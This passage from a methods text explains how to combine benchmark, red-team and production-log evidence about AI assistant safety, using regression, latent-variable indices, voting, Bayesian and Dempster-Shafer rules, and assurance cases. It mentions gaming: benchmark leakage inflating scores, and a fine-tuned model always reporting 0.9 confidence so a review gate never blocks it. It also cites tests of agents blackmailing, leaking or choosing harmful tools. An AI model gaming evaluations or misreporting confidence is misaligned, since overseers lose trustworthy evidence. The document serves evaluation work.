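Changing the weights in an index does not fix a flawed component. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, asks a model to label stored records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records found). If a proportion π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). With π at 52.7%, its score is 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results,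 all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe to some degree. An index that included this score would reward models for overusing the "unsafe" label. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records, would give the model that always answers "unsafe" a score of 0.5.

An index is most useful for tracking one product over time, with weights the developer fixed before seeing the results. It is much less useful for choosing between two systems that fail in different ways.

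### Predicting production rates from test scores

Regression estimates the conversion from data on past deployments, so the analyst doesn't choose the weights. Suppose a developer has benchmark and production failure rates for three earlier versions and a benchmark result for a fourth. The third version is the assistant from the running example.

| Version | Benchmark failures | Violations in production |
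|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.6% of conversations |
| 2 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 1% | predicted: 0.075% |

The analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the rates, log p = a + k log b, where b is the benchmark rate and p the production rate. Logarithms suit rates that change by multiples. Here p halved each time b halved, so k = 1 and p = 0.075 × b, which gives the prediction for version 4. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI fitted the same kind of line to earlier models' results as one baseline for its GPT-5.4 forecasts.

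The equation can relate two different units, prompts and conversations, because the fitted factor of 0.075 accounts for the difference between them. The factor also accounts for the unusual difficulty of the test prompts, the effect of the output filter and the habits of the users. The prediction assumes that all of these stay the same.

Even then the prediction is imprecise. If version 4 failed 10 of 1,000 prompts, an exact 95% interval for its benchmark rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which corresponds on the line to a production rate of 0.04% to 0.14%. The older production rates are uncertain too. For version 3, the log reviews were compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.10% to 0.38%, so its true conversion factor could lie between 0.05 and 0.19. The close fit to three points is also little evidence for the line, since it has two parameters, and predicting at 1% means extrapolating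 beyond the data.

Training on the test does worse damage. Suppose version 4's training data included two-thirds of the 1,000 benchmark prompts, together with model answers, and version 4 now handles all of those correctly. Its 10 failures all come from the other 333 prompts, where it fails 3% of the time. Users don't send the leaked prompts in production. If the old relation between fresh prompts and real use still holds, the production failure rate will be 0.075 × 3% = 0.225%, three times the forecast. The developer would have released a model that fails more often than version 3, believing that it had halved the failure rate.

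Constant leakage would do less harm, because the relation fails when leakage changes from one version to the next. If every version had trained on the same two-thirds of the prompts, the fitted factor would have been three times larger and the forecast would have been correct.

Evidence that it does change comes from tests of capability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models (models before the further training that turns them into assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake in one of them. The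 experimenters then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first to last. The adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some leaked items without having memorized them, but the strict matching also misses items memorized in paraphrase. Marking leaked items as failures would be a mistake in a regression, because version 4 would then have 677 failures in 1,000 and a predicted production rate of about 5%. The analyst should drop the leaked items and use the 3% from the rest, provided the two groups are otherwise similar.

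A developer can also make benchmark scores less predictive of performance on other tasks without leaking test questions into the training data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the model whose training documents most resembled a core set of benchmarks came first on that set but third on tasks outside it. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares benchmarks to IQ tests, where coaching raises people's scores on the practised component but makes the test less predictive of how they do on other tasks.

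One way to check for an inflated benchmark score is to alter the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, two coding agents attempted 89 familiar tasks and then versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. A developer can separate this effect from inflation by also running earlier versions of the model on the new prompts. If only the latest version does unexpectedly badly, its benchmark score was probably inflated. Writing new prompts for each release costs money, but without them the developer cannot tell whether the conversion factor still applies.

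### One hidden capability behind many scores

The regression needed a benchmark that had been run on every version. But developers retire old benchmarks as models begin to score near 100%, so some versions have no score on some benchmarks. A latent-variable model can work with these gaps. It assumes that the scores depend on a quantity nobody can observe directly, and it infers that quantity from whichever scores exist.

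Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a model at the research organisation Epoch AI with co-authors from Google DeepMind. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

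Ho and colleagues fitted it by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to put all the scores on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. Since σ(−1) is about 0.27, the second benchmark must be one unit harder. Another model that took only the second benchmark and scored 50% is then one unit more capable than the first model, and would be expected to score σ(1), or 73%, on the first benchmark. If no model had taken both, the scores would not have determined the difference in difficulty or the difference in capability. They therefore dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark results.

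Overlap still leaves the scale's zero point and unit undetermined. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a public ranking of models, uses the same equation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. The slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. A model needs about 35 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near 0 or 1 provide little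 information about the model's position on the index.

Sparse overlap is a problem even for a large laboratory. According to a secondary summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, but too few results link these to the public benchmarks for anyone to compare its internal scores directly with the published index.

Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number is enough, though they acknowledge that this is false. The fit is still fairly good, with an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The method also has a hidden weighting because its inputs are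 whole-benchmark averages, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the result.

For capability tests, other evidence also favours one dominant factor, a latent variable that makes scores on many tests rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Because scores are correlated, missing ones are fairly predictable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted GPT-4.1's remaining benchmark scores from a few known ones and the results of 34 older models. The median error was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 with ten.

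### Safety scores do not share one factor

A developer who wants a single safety number would need the same structure in safety tests, and studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly haven't found it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so an evaluator who knows that a model refuses bomb-making questions can infer almost nothing about whether it repeats common falsehoods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the data can't cleanly distinguish a two-factor solution from a three-factor one.

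Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether two separate latent traits predicted the models' answers better than one shared trait. They measured the gain in AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Separate traits added 0.012 among capability benchmarks with the same stated concept, 0.032 among safety benchmarks with the same stated concept, and 0.062 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. The gains are small, but they consistently show that safety benchmarks have less in common with each other than capability benchmarks do.

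Whether safety is separate from capability depends on the safety test used. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This makes sense because the right answer to many BBQ questions is "can't be determined", so a model can fail through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents choose harmful tools, found only a weak relation with general capability. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into one score, which correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they increased the number of models from 21 to 40. They did not claim that there is a common safety factor, and the 18 models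 with complete results were too few to support that claim.

A factor may also reflect how the benchmarks are scored rather than a trait of the model. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank models better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Benchmarks that use a language model as judge ranked models especially similarly. So a latent "safety" score fitted to several such benchmarks might partly measure how well a model's style suits the judge.

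An analyst can allow for several factors by estimating several abilities for each system and weighting them differently for each benchmark. This model has more parameters, so fitting it requires more overlapping systems, and the developer with five versions again has too few.

### Fitting in red-team results and production rates

All of these studies gave every model the same fixed items. That is what makes the difficulty D_b a property of the benchmark alone. Production logs break this condition, because each deployed system meets its own users. Its difficulty becomes D_m, with a different value for each system, and the equation for the log reads

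success rate(m) = σ(α (C_m − D_m))

Only the difference between C_m and D_m affects the rate, so the log can't determine either one on its own. With α = 1, a violation rate of 0.15% means a difference of 6.5, and a rate of 0.30% means 5.8. The second system may be 0.7 units less safe, or equally safe with users who are 0.7 units harder to handle. Benchmark scores could supply C_m, but only by assuming that the same trait governs both settings, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

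Developers can get around this by creating overlap deliberately. If a developer releases a new version gradually and assigns users at random to the old or new version, both versions face the same mix of requests for a few weeks, so the difficulty is the same for both. Repeating this with each release links successive versions in a chain, much as models tested on two benchmarks link those benchmarks. The chain works only within one product, and errors accumulate along it.

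Production failures are also too rare for the fitting methods above. If the model predicts a violation rate of 0.15% and the true rate is 0.30%, the miss adds about 0.000002 to the total squared error in a least-squares fit. A five-point miss on a benchmark adds 0.0025, about a thousand times as much, so a doubling of real violations would barely affect the fit. The current Epoch method moves any score outside the range 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearest end, so violation rates of 0.05% and 0.01% would both become 0.1%. An analyst could instead use a method that takes into account the counts behind each rate and their sampling weights.

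Red-team results are even harder to include, because attackers adapt to each reply, so two systems never face exactly the same items. When one trick works, the team tries it on other goals, so the 12 goals reached in the running example may reflect two or three weaknesses rather than 12 separate pieces of evidence. The rate also depends on how the team counts attempts, which affects whether the sources measure the same thing. Replaying the same attacks on every version would keep the items fixed, but the developer has usually patched those attacks, so the new version will look safer than it would against new ones. It is better to have one team attack the old and new versions in the same fortnight, with the same number of attempts and in random order. Even this only compares those two versions, because the team will have learned more by the next exercise.

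A short fixed test can be carried over from testing to deployment with little trouble. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated that 40 items are enough to tell apart 99.5% of the pairs among their 134 models on at least one benchmark. A developer could run such a test through the live product every week and compare the estimated ability with the pre-release estimate. A shift would show that something had changed, perhaps a system prompt or a switch to a cheaper version of the model, and that the conversion factor from earlier versions may no longer hold. The test wouldn't measure how often users run into failures, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not claim that even the full benchmarks predict safety in deployment.

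## Combining separate verdicts

At the decision level, the red team, the benchmark team and the log reviewers each report a verdict, and the analyst combines only those verdicts. The analyst therefore doesn't have to fit red-team results into a shared model, which is hard to do.

The main advantage of combining verdicts is that evaluators can analyze each source with the method that suits it. A developer can replace a benchmark that has become too easy, or add a second red team, without refitting a model of all the sources. An outside firm can report "limit exceeded" without sharing its transcripts. The result is also easy to audit, since anyone with the verdicts, their dates and the combination rule can recalculate it by hand.

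### What the verdicts must have in common

Suppose the benchmark team in the running example reports a fail because 2% of prompts failed and the target was 1%. The red team reports a fail because it reached 12 of its 40 goals. The log reviewers report a pass because about 0.15% of conversations contained a violation and the limit is 0.2%. The majority verdict is "fail", but it isn't a verdict on any particular proposition, because each team judged a different one.

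The analyst has to choose one proposition that specifies the system and the period, such as "version 3, with its June system prompt and filters, produced violations in more than 0.2% of real conversations in June". The log review provides direct evidence about this proposition, while the benchmark and the red team provide indirect evidence. Their alarms are informative only to the extent that they go off more often for versions that breach the 0.2% limit than for versions that don't.

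The analyst needs two rates for each source. The true positive rate is the share of real breaches for which the source raises an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of sound versions for which it raises one. For a classifier that flags single conversations, a few thousand labelled conversations may be enough to estimate both. Verdicts on a whole system are much harder to check, because each released version supplies only one case. A developer with an unusually long record might find that the benchmark alarm went off for 3 of the 5 versions that breached the limit and 3 of the 20 that did not. That gives rates of 60% and 15%, both very uncertain.

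If the verdict is a probability, it also has to be calibrated. For example, about 90% of the cases that the source rates at 90% should turn out to be true. Classifier scores often lie between 0 and 1 without being calibrated. If only 60% of the conversations with a score of 0.9 contain a violation, an analyst who treats the score as a probability uses odds of 9 to 1 when the real odds are 1.5 to 1. The usual remedy is to group labelled cases by score and replace each score with the share of violations in its group.

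### Voting and gates

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to count alarms. Suppose three detectors read every conversation, each catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent. If one alarm is enough to flag a conversation, a violation is missed only when all three detectors miss it, so the combined true positive rate is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. A harmless conversation goes unflagged only when all three pass it, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If at least two alarms are required, the true positive rate is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6%.

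The last two columns apply these rates to a month with 1,000,000 conversations and 1,500 violations, close to the estimate in the running example.

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 5% | 1,200 | 49,925 |
| Any alarm | 99.2% | 14.3% | 1,488 | 142,411 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 1,344 | 7,239 |
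| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 768 | 125 |

"Two of three" beats a single detector on both measures, which is the strongest argument for voting. Requiring all three alarms makes about six in seven flags correct but misses almost half the violations. The choice depends on how much harm a missed violation does and how many conversations reviewers can read. A team that can read 10,000 conversations a month could handle "two of three", while "any alarm" would send it almost 144,000. These figures assume that the detectors' errors are independent. Voting would help less if the detectors failed on the same conversations.

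A gate applies detectors in sequence. If a detector that uses little compute passes only the conversations it flags to a second one, the pair catches 960 violations and raises 2,496 false alarms, the same as if the developer had run both on every conversation and required both to flag. The second detector processes about 51,000 conversations instead of a million, so it can be a slower model that uses more compute.

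Release processes often have one gate for each source and block the release if a version fails any of them. This applies the "any alarm" rule to the whole system. If each of three gates independently fails 5% of sound versions, the process blocks 14.3% of them, and with ten such gates it blocks 40%. Teams will be tempted to grant exceptions long before the rate gets that high. It is probably better to keep hard gates for a few severe failures and combine the remaining verdicts in another way. If a red team has obtained working instructions for a weapon, and others have confirmed it, a benchmark pass and a log with no alarms should not override that finding.

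### Updating a probability

Giving each source an equal vote ignores differences in their reliability. Bayesian updating instead weights each verdict by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdict if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, if the claim is that the system breaches its violation limit, the ratio for an alarm is the source's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. If the source raises no alarm, the ratio is the share of breaching versions it misses divided by the share of sound versions it passes.

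| Source | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |
| Red team | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.50 |
| Log monitor | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |

The analyst starts from a prior probability, converts it to odds and multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

A 10% prior probability of a breach is odds of 1 to 9. The benchmark alarm raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The red team's alarm raises them to 12 to 9 (57%), and the log monitor's alarm raises them to 60 to 9 (87%). No alarm on its own would have made a breach more likely than not. If only the log monitor had not raised an alarm, the probability would have been 43%, and if none of the three had, it would have been 1.4%.

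Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true state, an error by one source doesn't change the probability of an error by another. If the red team's attempts set off the log monitor, the two alarms partly reflect the same event, and 87% is too high.

The inputs are uncertain too. With a prior of 1% instead of 10%, the same three alarms give a final probability of only 38%. The benchmark's likelihood ratio of 4 came from 3 alarms in 5 breaches and 3 in 20 sound versions, and a standard approximate 95% interval for it is about 1.1 to 14. Over that interval, the final probability goes from 65% to 96%, even if the prior and the other two ratios are exactly right. A developer should report the 65% to 96% range along with the 87%.

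The developer can still use the calculation to decide. Odds of 60 to 9 are nearly 7 to 1, so holding the release is the better choice unless a needless delay would be about seven times as bad as releasing a system in breach. At 65% the factor is about 2. If releasing a system in breach would be worse than a needless delay, the developer should hold the release at either end of the range and needn't wait for better error rates.

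### Leaving some belief on "unknown"

Bayesian updating requires probabilities even where the analyst has no basis for them. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a failure that one of three components could have caused. An expert assigns a probability of 0.3 to component A and knows nothing about B and C. A conventional analysis could split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C a precise 0.35 each with no evidence for that split.

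Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets a source leave that question open. The source divides a belief mass of 1 among single possibilities and sets of possibilities. Mass on the set of all possibilities represents what the source doesn't know. A claim's belief is the total mass committed to it, and its plausibility is the total mass that doesn't contradict it. Under the usual interpretation, the claim's probability lies between the two.

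To combine two sources, the analyst multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. Pairs with nothing in common are contradictions. Dempster's rule removes their total, K, and scales up the rest:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), summing over all pairs B and C whose overlap is A

K = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summing over all pairs with no overlap

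Suppose the red team puts 0.6 on "breach" and leaves 0.4 unknown, while the log reviewers put 0.5 on "within the limit" and leave 0.5 unknown.

| | Log review: within the limit (0.5) | Log review: unknown (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Red team: breach (0.6) | Contradiction, 0.30 | Breach, 0.30 |
| Red team: unknown (0.4) | Within the limit, 0.20 | Unknown, 0.20 |

Here K is 0.30. Dividing the other products by 0.70 gives 0.43 for a breach and 0.29 each for "within the limit" and "unknown". The belief in a breach is 43% and its plausibility is 71%. The 29-point gap is the share that both sources leave unknown, which a single probability wouldn't show.

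Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample shows what can happen when sources conflict. In Sentz and Ferson's version, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They share only the brain tumour diagnosis, which gets a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All other pairs of diagnoses are contradictory, so K is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives 1, which makes a brain tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

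The same could happen to a developer looking for the cause of a rise in violations. If the benchmark team is 99% sure the cause is a bad model update, the log team is 99% sure it is a broken filter, and both assign the remaining 1% to the system prompt, Dempster's rule assigns 100% belief to the system prompt as the cause.

The rule is only part of the problem, though. Each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis a mass of exactly zero and left nothing unknown, so if both are right about what they rule out, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. Multiplying the two sets of numbers as ordinary probabilities would give the same answer. If each doctor instead puts 0.98 on the favoured diagnosis, 0.01 on the tumour and 0.01 on "unknown", Dempster's rule gives 0.49 each for meningitis and concussion, and the tumour falls from certainty to 0.015. The result therefore depends heavily on the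 mass assigned to "unknown", a number that people rarely think hard about.

The proposed repairs differ in what they do with the contradictions. This table applies several of them to the doctors' original numbers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Tumour 1 |
| Yager's rule: count contradictions as unknown | Tumour 0.0001, unknown 0.9999 |
| Averaging the two sources | Meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495, tumour 0.01 |
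| Dubois and Prade's disjunctive rule: assign each product to "either one" | "Meningitis or concussion" 0.9801, other pairs 0.0198, tumour 0.0001 |

Sentz and Ferson describe Yager's rule as epistemologically honest because it doesn't change the evidence by scaling the conflict away, but it can leave the developer with almost nothing to act on. They consider an "and" rule such as Dempster's appropriate when all the sources are reliable, and an "or" rule appropriate when only one of many is. Shafer's remedy was to discount the sources before combining them, multiplying each one's belief by a factor for its reliability. That requires the analyst to know how reliable each source is, which brings back the problem of error rates.

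Xiao and Qin (2018), in *A Weighted Combination Method for Conflicting Evidence in Multi-Sensor Data Fusion*, argue against changing Dempster's rule, partly because many replacements make the result depend on the order in which evidence arrives. They also think it unreasonable to blame the rule when a faulty sensor caused the conflict. Their method weights each source by its agreement with the others and by how much information it carries, averages the masses with those weights, and then applies Dempster's rule. They tested it on an example with five sensors and three possible objects, where one sensor disagreed strongly with the rest. Dempster's rule alone never favoured object a, however many sensors supported it. With all five reports, simple averaging before combination gave object a 83.89%, an earlier weighted average gave it 94.99%, and their method gave it 97.13%.

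Such weighting would be risky for AI evaluation because it assumes that a source that disagrees with the others is probably wrong. A red team may disagree with a benchmark and a log monitor because only the red team looked for the failure. In the example, two of the five sensors gave reports with the maximum similarity of 1.0, so each fully supported the other. Two benchmarks with nearly the same prompts would support each other in the same way.

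An older dispute concerns whether Dempster's rule is valid at all. *On the Combinality of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* lists a 1979 memorandum by Zadeh on the question. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) recast the theory as retrieving records from a relational database, which led him to conjecture limits on when evidence can be combined. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, answered with a different relational model, which treats masses as conditional distributions and in which the conjecture doesn't prevent the use of Dempster's rule. Brodzik and Enders, in *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, present a case with some conflict in which the rule and the laws of probability give different values.

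A developer who knows the sources' error rates should probably use Bayesian updating, since those rates can be checked against past outcomes. It is less clear how anyone would check whether a red team should have assigned "breach" a mass of 0.6 rather than 0.4. Dempster-Shafer theory is more useful when a source has little evidence on part of the question, because it stops the analyst from treating ignorance as a pass.

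### What "nothing found" is worth

Ignorance and a pass are easiest to confuse when a source finds no failures. If n independent trials are representative of real use and none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the reviewers in the running example had found no violations in their 2,000 random unflagged conversations, the rate among such conversations could still have been as high as 0.15%. To lower this bound to 0.05%, they would need 6,000 conversations without a violation. This bound holds only if the reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they catch only 80%, it rises to 3/(0.8n) for n conversations, or about 0.19% for 2,000. And if the 2,000 conversations came from 20 heavy users, they would provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent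 conversations.

A red-team search doesn't meet these conditions. If a team made 400 attempts without success, 3/n would give 0.75%, but that figure wouldn't bound the success rate of real attacks, because the attempts aren't a random sample of them. The attempts also aren't independent, since attackers adapt and reuse techniques. All 400 might fail while a technique the team never thought of works every time. The number of attempts measures effort, and more attempts along the same lines add little information.

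A red team that finds nothing can still provide evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. The red team in the earlier table raises an alarm for 60% of breaches and 20% of sound versions, so the likelihood ratio for no alarm is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. That lowers a 10% probability of breach to about 5%. The probability would fall further if a better team raised no alarm, and should stay at 10% if the team never finds anything.

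A developer can estimate how well a red team finds weaknesses by planting some in a test copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. A team that finds six out of ten might find a similar share of real weaknesses, although people tend to plant kinds they already know about. In Dempster-Shafer terms, most of the mass from a short search that finds nothing belongs on "unknown".

### A trial on simulated security logs

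Combination rules are simpler in theory than in a working system. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) compared several rules on fused security logs. The study simulated a company with 200 people and 35 log sources, which produced about 415,000 events a day, and injected 26 types of attack. Detectors raised signals about a person, device or service, and a fusion rule combined those signals into an alert. The study covered security alerts, not failures of an AI assistant.

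One of the rules was noisy-OR, which combines the current risk score r with a new signal of weight w to give a new score of 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of 0.5 give 0.75. Dempster's rule gives the same result when each source puts its weight on "attack" and the rest on "unknown". A second version discounts each signal by how often its detector fires. Canale measured the share of attacks each rule found at its own threshold and the share it found with at most ten false positives a day.

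| Rule | Attacks found at its own threshold | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of signals | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Highest single signal | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR discounted for frequent signals | 62% | 30 | 49% |

Three of the rules find almost the same share of attacks at their own thresholds and differ mainly in their false alarms. Canale also tried a learned likelihood ratio, which multiplies evidence as in the 87% example. On simulated periods held out of training, it found 37% of attacks within the budget, compared with 45% for discounted noisy-OR and 59% for a model trained to weight the detectors. Signals from related detectors are unlikely to be independent, which may explain part of the shortfall.

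To find out what each source contributed, he replayed one run with one layer of logs removed at a time. Without the runtime layer, which records what programs and network connections are doing, three methods each found only 28% of attacks, down from 72% for discounted noisy-OR, 69% for simple pattern matching and 78% for a method that spreads risk between linked people, devices and services. A better combination rule did not help once the main evidence was gone. Removing the control plane, where operators manage jobs and machines, lowered the linking method's detection rate by 14 points. Removing other layers mostly reduced fusion's rate by 3 to 8 points each, but removing the observability layer (traces, call counts and metrics) made no measurable difference, though it supplied 14% of the log volume. A developer could test AI evaluation data the same way, by leaving out each source in turn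 and checking which past failures the combined verdict would have missed.

Matching signals to the right subject and period also mattered. When Canale removed the inventory that linked devices to their owners, fusion produced 64% more false positives, because a person's laptop and account became two subjects, each with half the evidence. When he raised the half-life of a signal's weight from 1 hour to 24 hours, old alarms accumulated faster than useful evidence, so false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day and the share of attacks found within the budget fell from 56% to 33%.

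The calibration results give reason not to read alert scores as probabilities. Canale used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Discounted noisy-OR scored 0.24, even though it ranked alerts well enough to find half the attacks within the budget. The linking method, using detection rules tuned to the environment, scored 0.10. Two commercial language models that reviewed the alerts and gave confidence levels scored 0.25 and 0.18. The Brier score also depends on how well a method separates attacks from harmless events and how common attacks are, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

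A small model that Canale fine-tuned for the same job gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because all its training examples had used that value. His gate let a model close an alert only at a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the confidence test never blocked this model. He recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability of its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training, but he didn't test this.

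The gate also had a condition that didn't depend on stated confidence. In the complete system, any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to human analysts. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached the analysts regardless of what the language model decided. Gemini 4 reviewed the remaining alerts and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 attacks. On three new periods, it lost four attacks. In an earlier test without such a gate, on a single two-day period, language models removed about 90% of the false positives but also left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks without any alert.

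The simulation favored fusion, since every layer kept logs and every identifier was available unless Canale removed it. It also contained about 35 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company would see. On real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and had no identity tables, his systems found red-team activity within the alert budget only once.

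## Keeping the evidence separate in a structured argument

Pooling records, fitting rates and combining verdicts all produce one number or one decision. A developer can instead keep the sources separate and weigh them in an assurance case, which engineers usually call a safety case when the claim is about safety. This is useful mainly because the sources support different claims. A log review is evidence of how often the assistant fails, and a red-team transcript is evidence of what it can be made to do, so any single number leaves out part of the evidence from one of them.

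### What one failure proves

A reproducible red-team success proves that a failure is possible, without an estimate of how often it occurs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support comparisons between systems, but they exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism. They call it a type of "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour and reveals problems nobody had thought to look for.

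*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies how much a reproduced success and a clean run each change the odds that a system can produce a certain output at all. If the test procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies those odds by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. If the output is rare, a clean run barely changes the odds, however many prompts the tester used.

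The same failure is much weaker evidence about frequency. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, and the two hypotheses are that the system fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A run with no failures favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. A run with one failure also favours the lower rate, by nearly 7 to 1, because a system with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times. If the hypotheses are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, but only by 1.54 to 1. So one transcript can be nearly conclusive evidence that a failure is possible, but weak or even reassuring evidence about how often it happens. Kaur warns that dividing one kind of ratio by the other gives the failure an apparent eighteenfold advantage, which is meaningless because the two ratios concern different questions.

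### An assurance case for the invented assistant

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the top claim is that version 3 of the assistant, with its June system prompt and filters, is acceptable for public use. The developer decides that this claim depends on three sub-claims. Suppose also that eight of the red team's 40 goals concerned severe harm, such as instructions for a weapon, and that the team reached none of those eight.

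| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: fewer than 0.2% of real conversations contain a violation | The two log reviews | Estimate 0.15%, range about 0.10% to 0.38%; not established |
| Worst case: no known attack obtains severe output | The red-team exercise | None of eight severe goals reached; holds for the attacks tried |
| Detection: the classifier flags at least half of all violations | The two log reviews | Estimate 67%, range about a quarter to 99%; not established |

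The 67% comes from the estimates of 1,000 violations among flagged conversations and 497.5 among the rest. The benchmark failure rate fell from 4% for version 2 to 2% for version 3, which supports a claim that ordinary behaviour hasn't got worse but has no direct bearing on the 0.2% limit.

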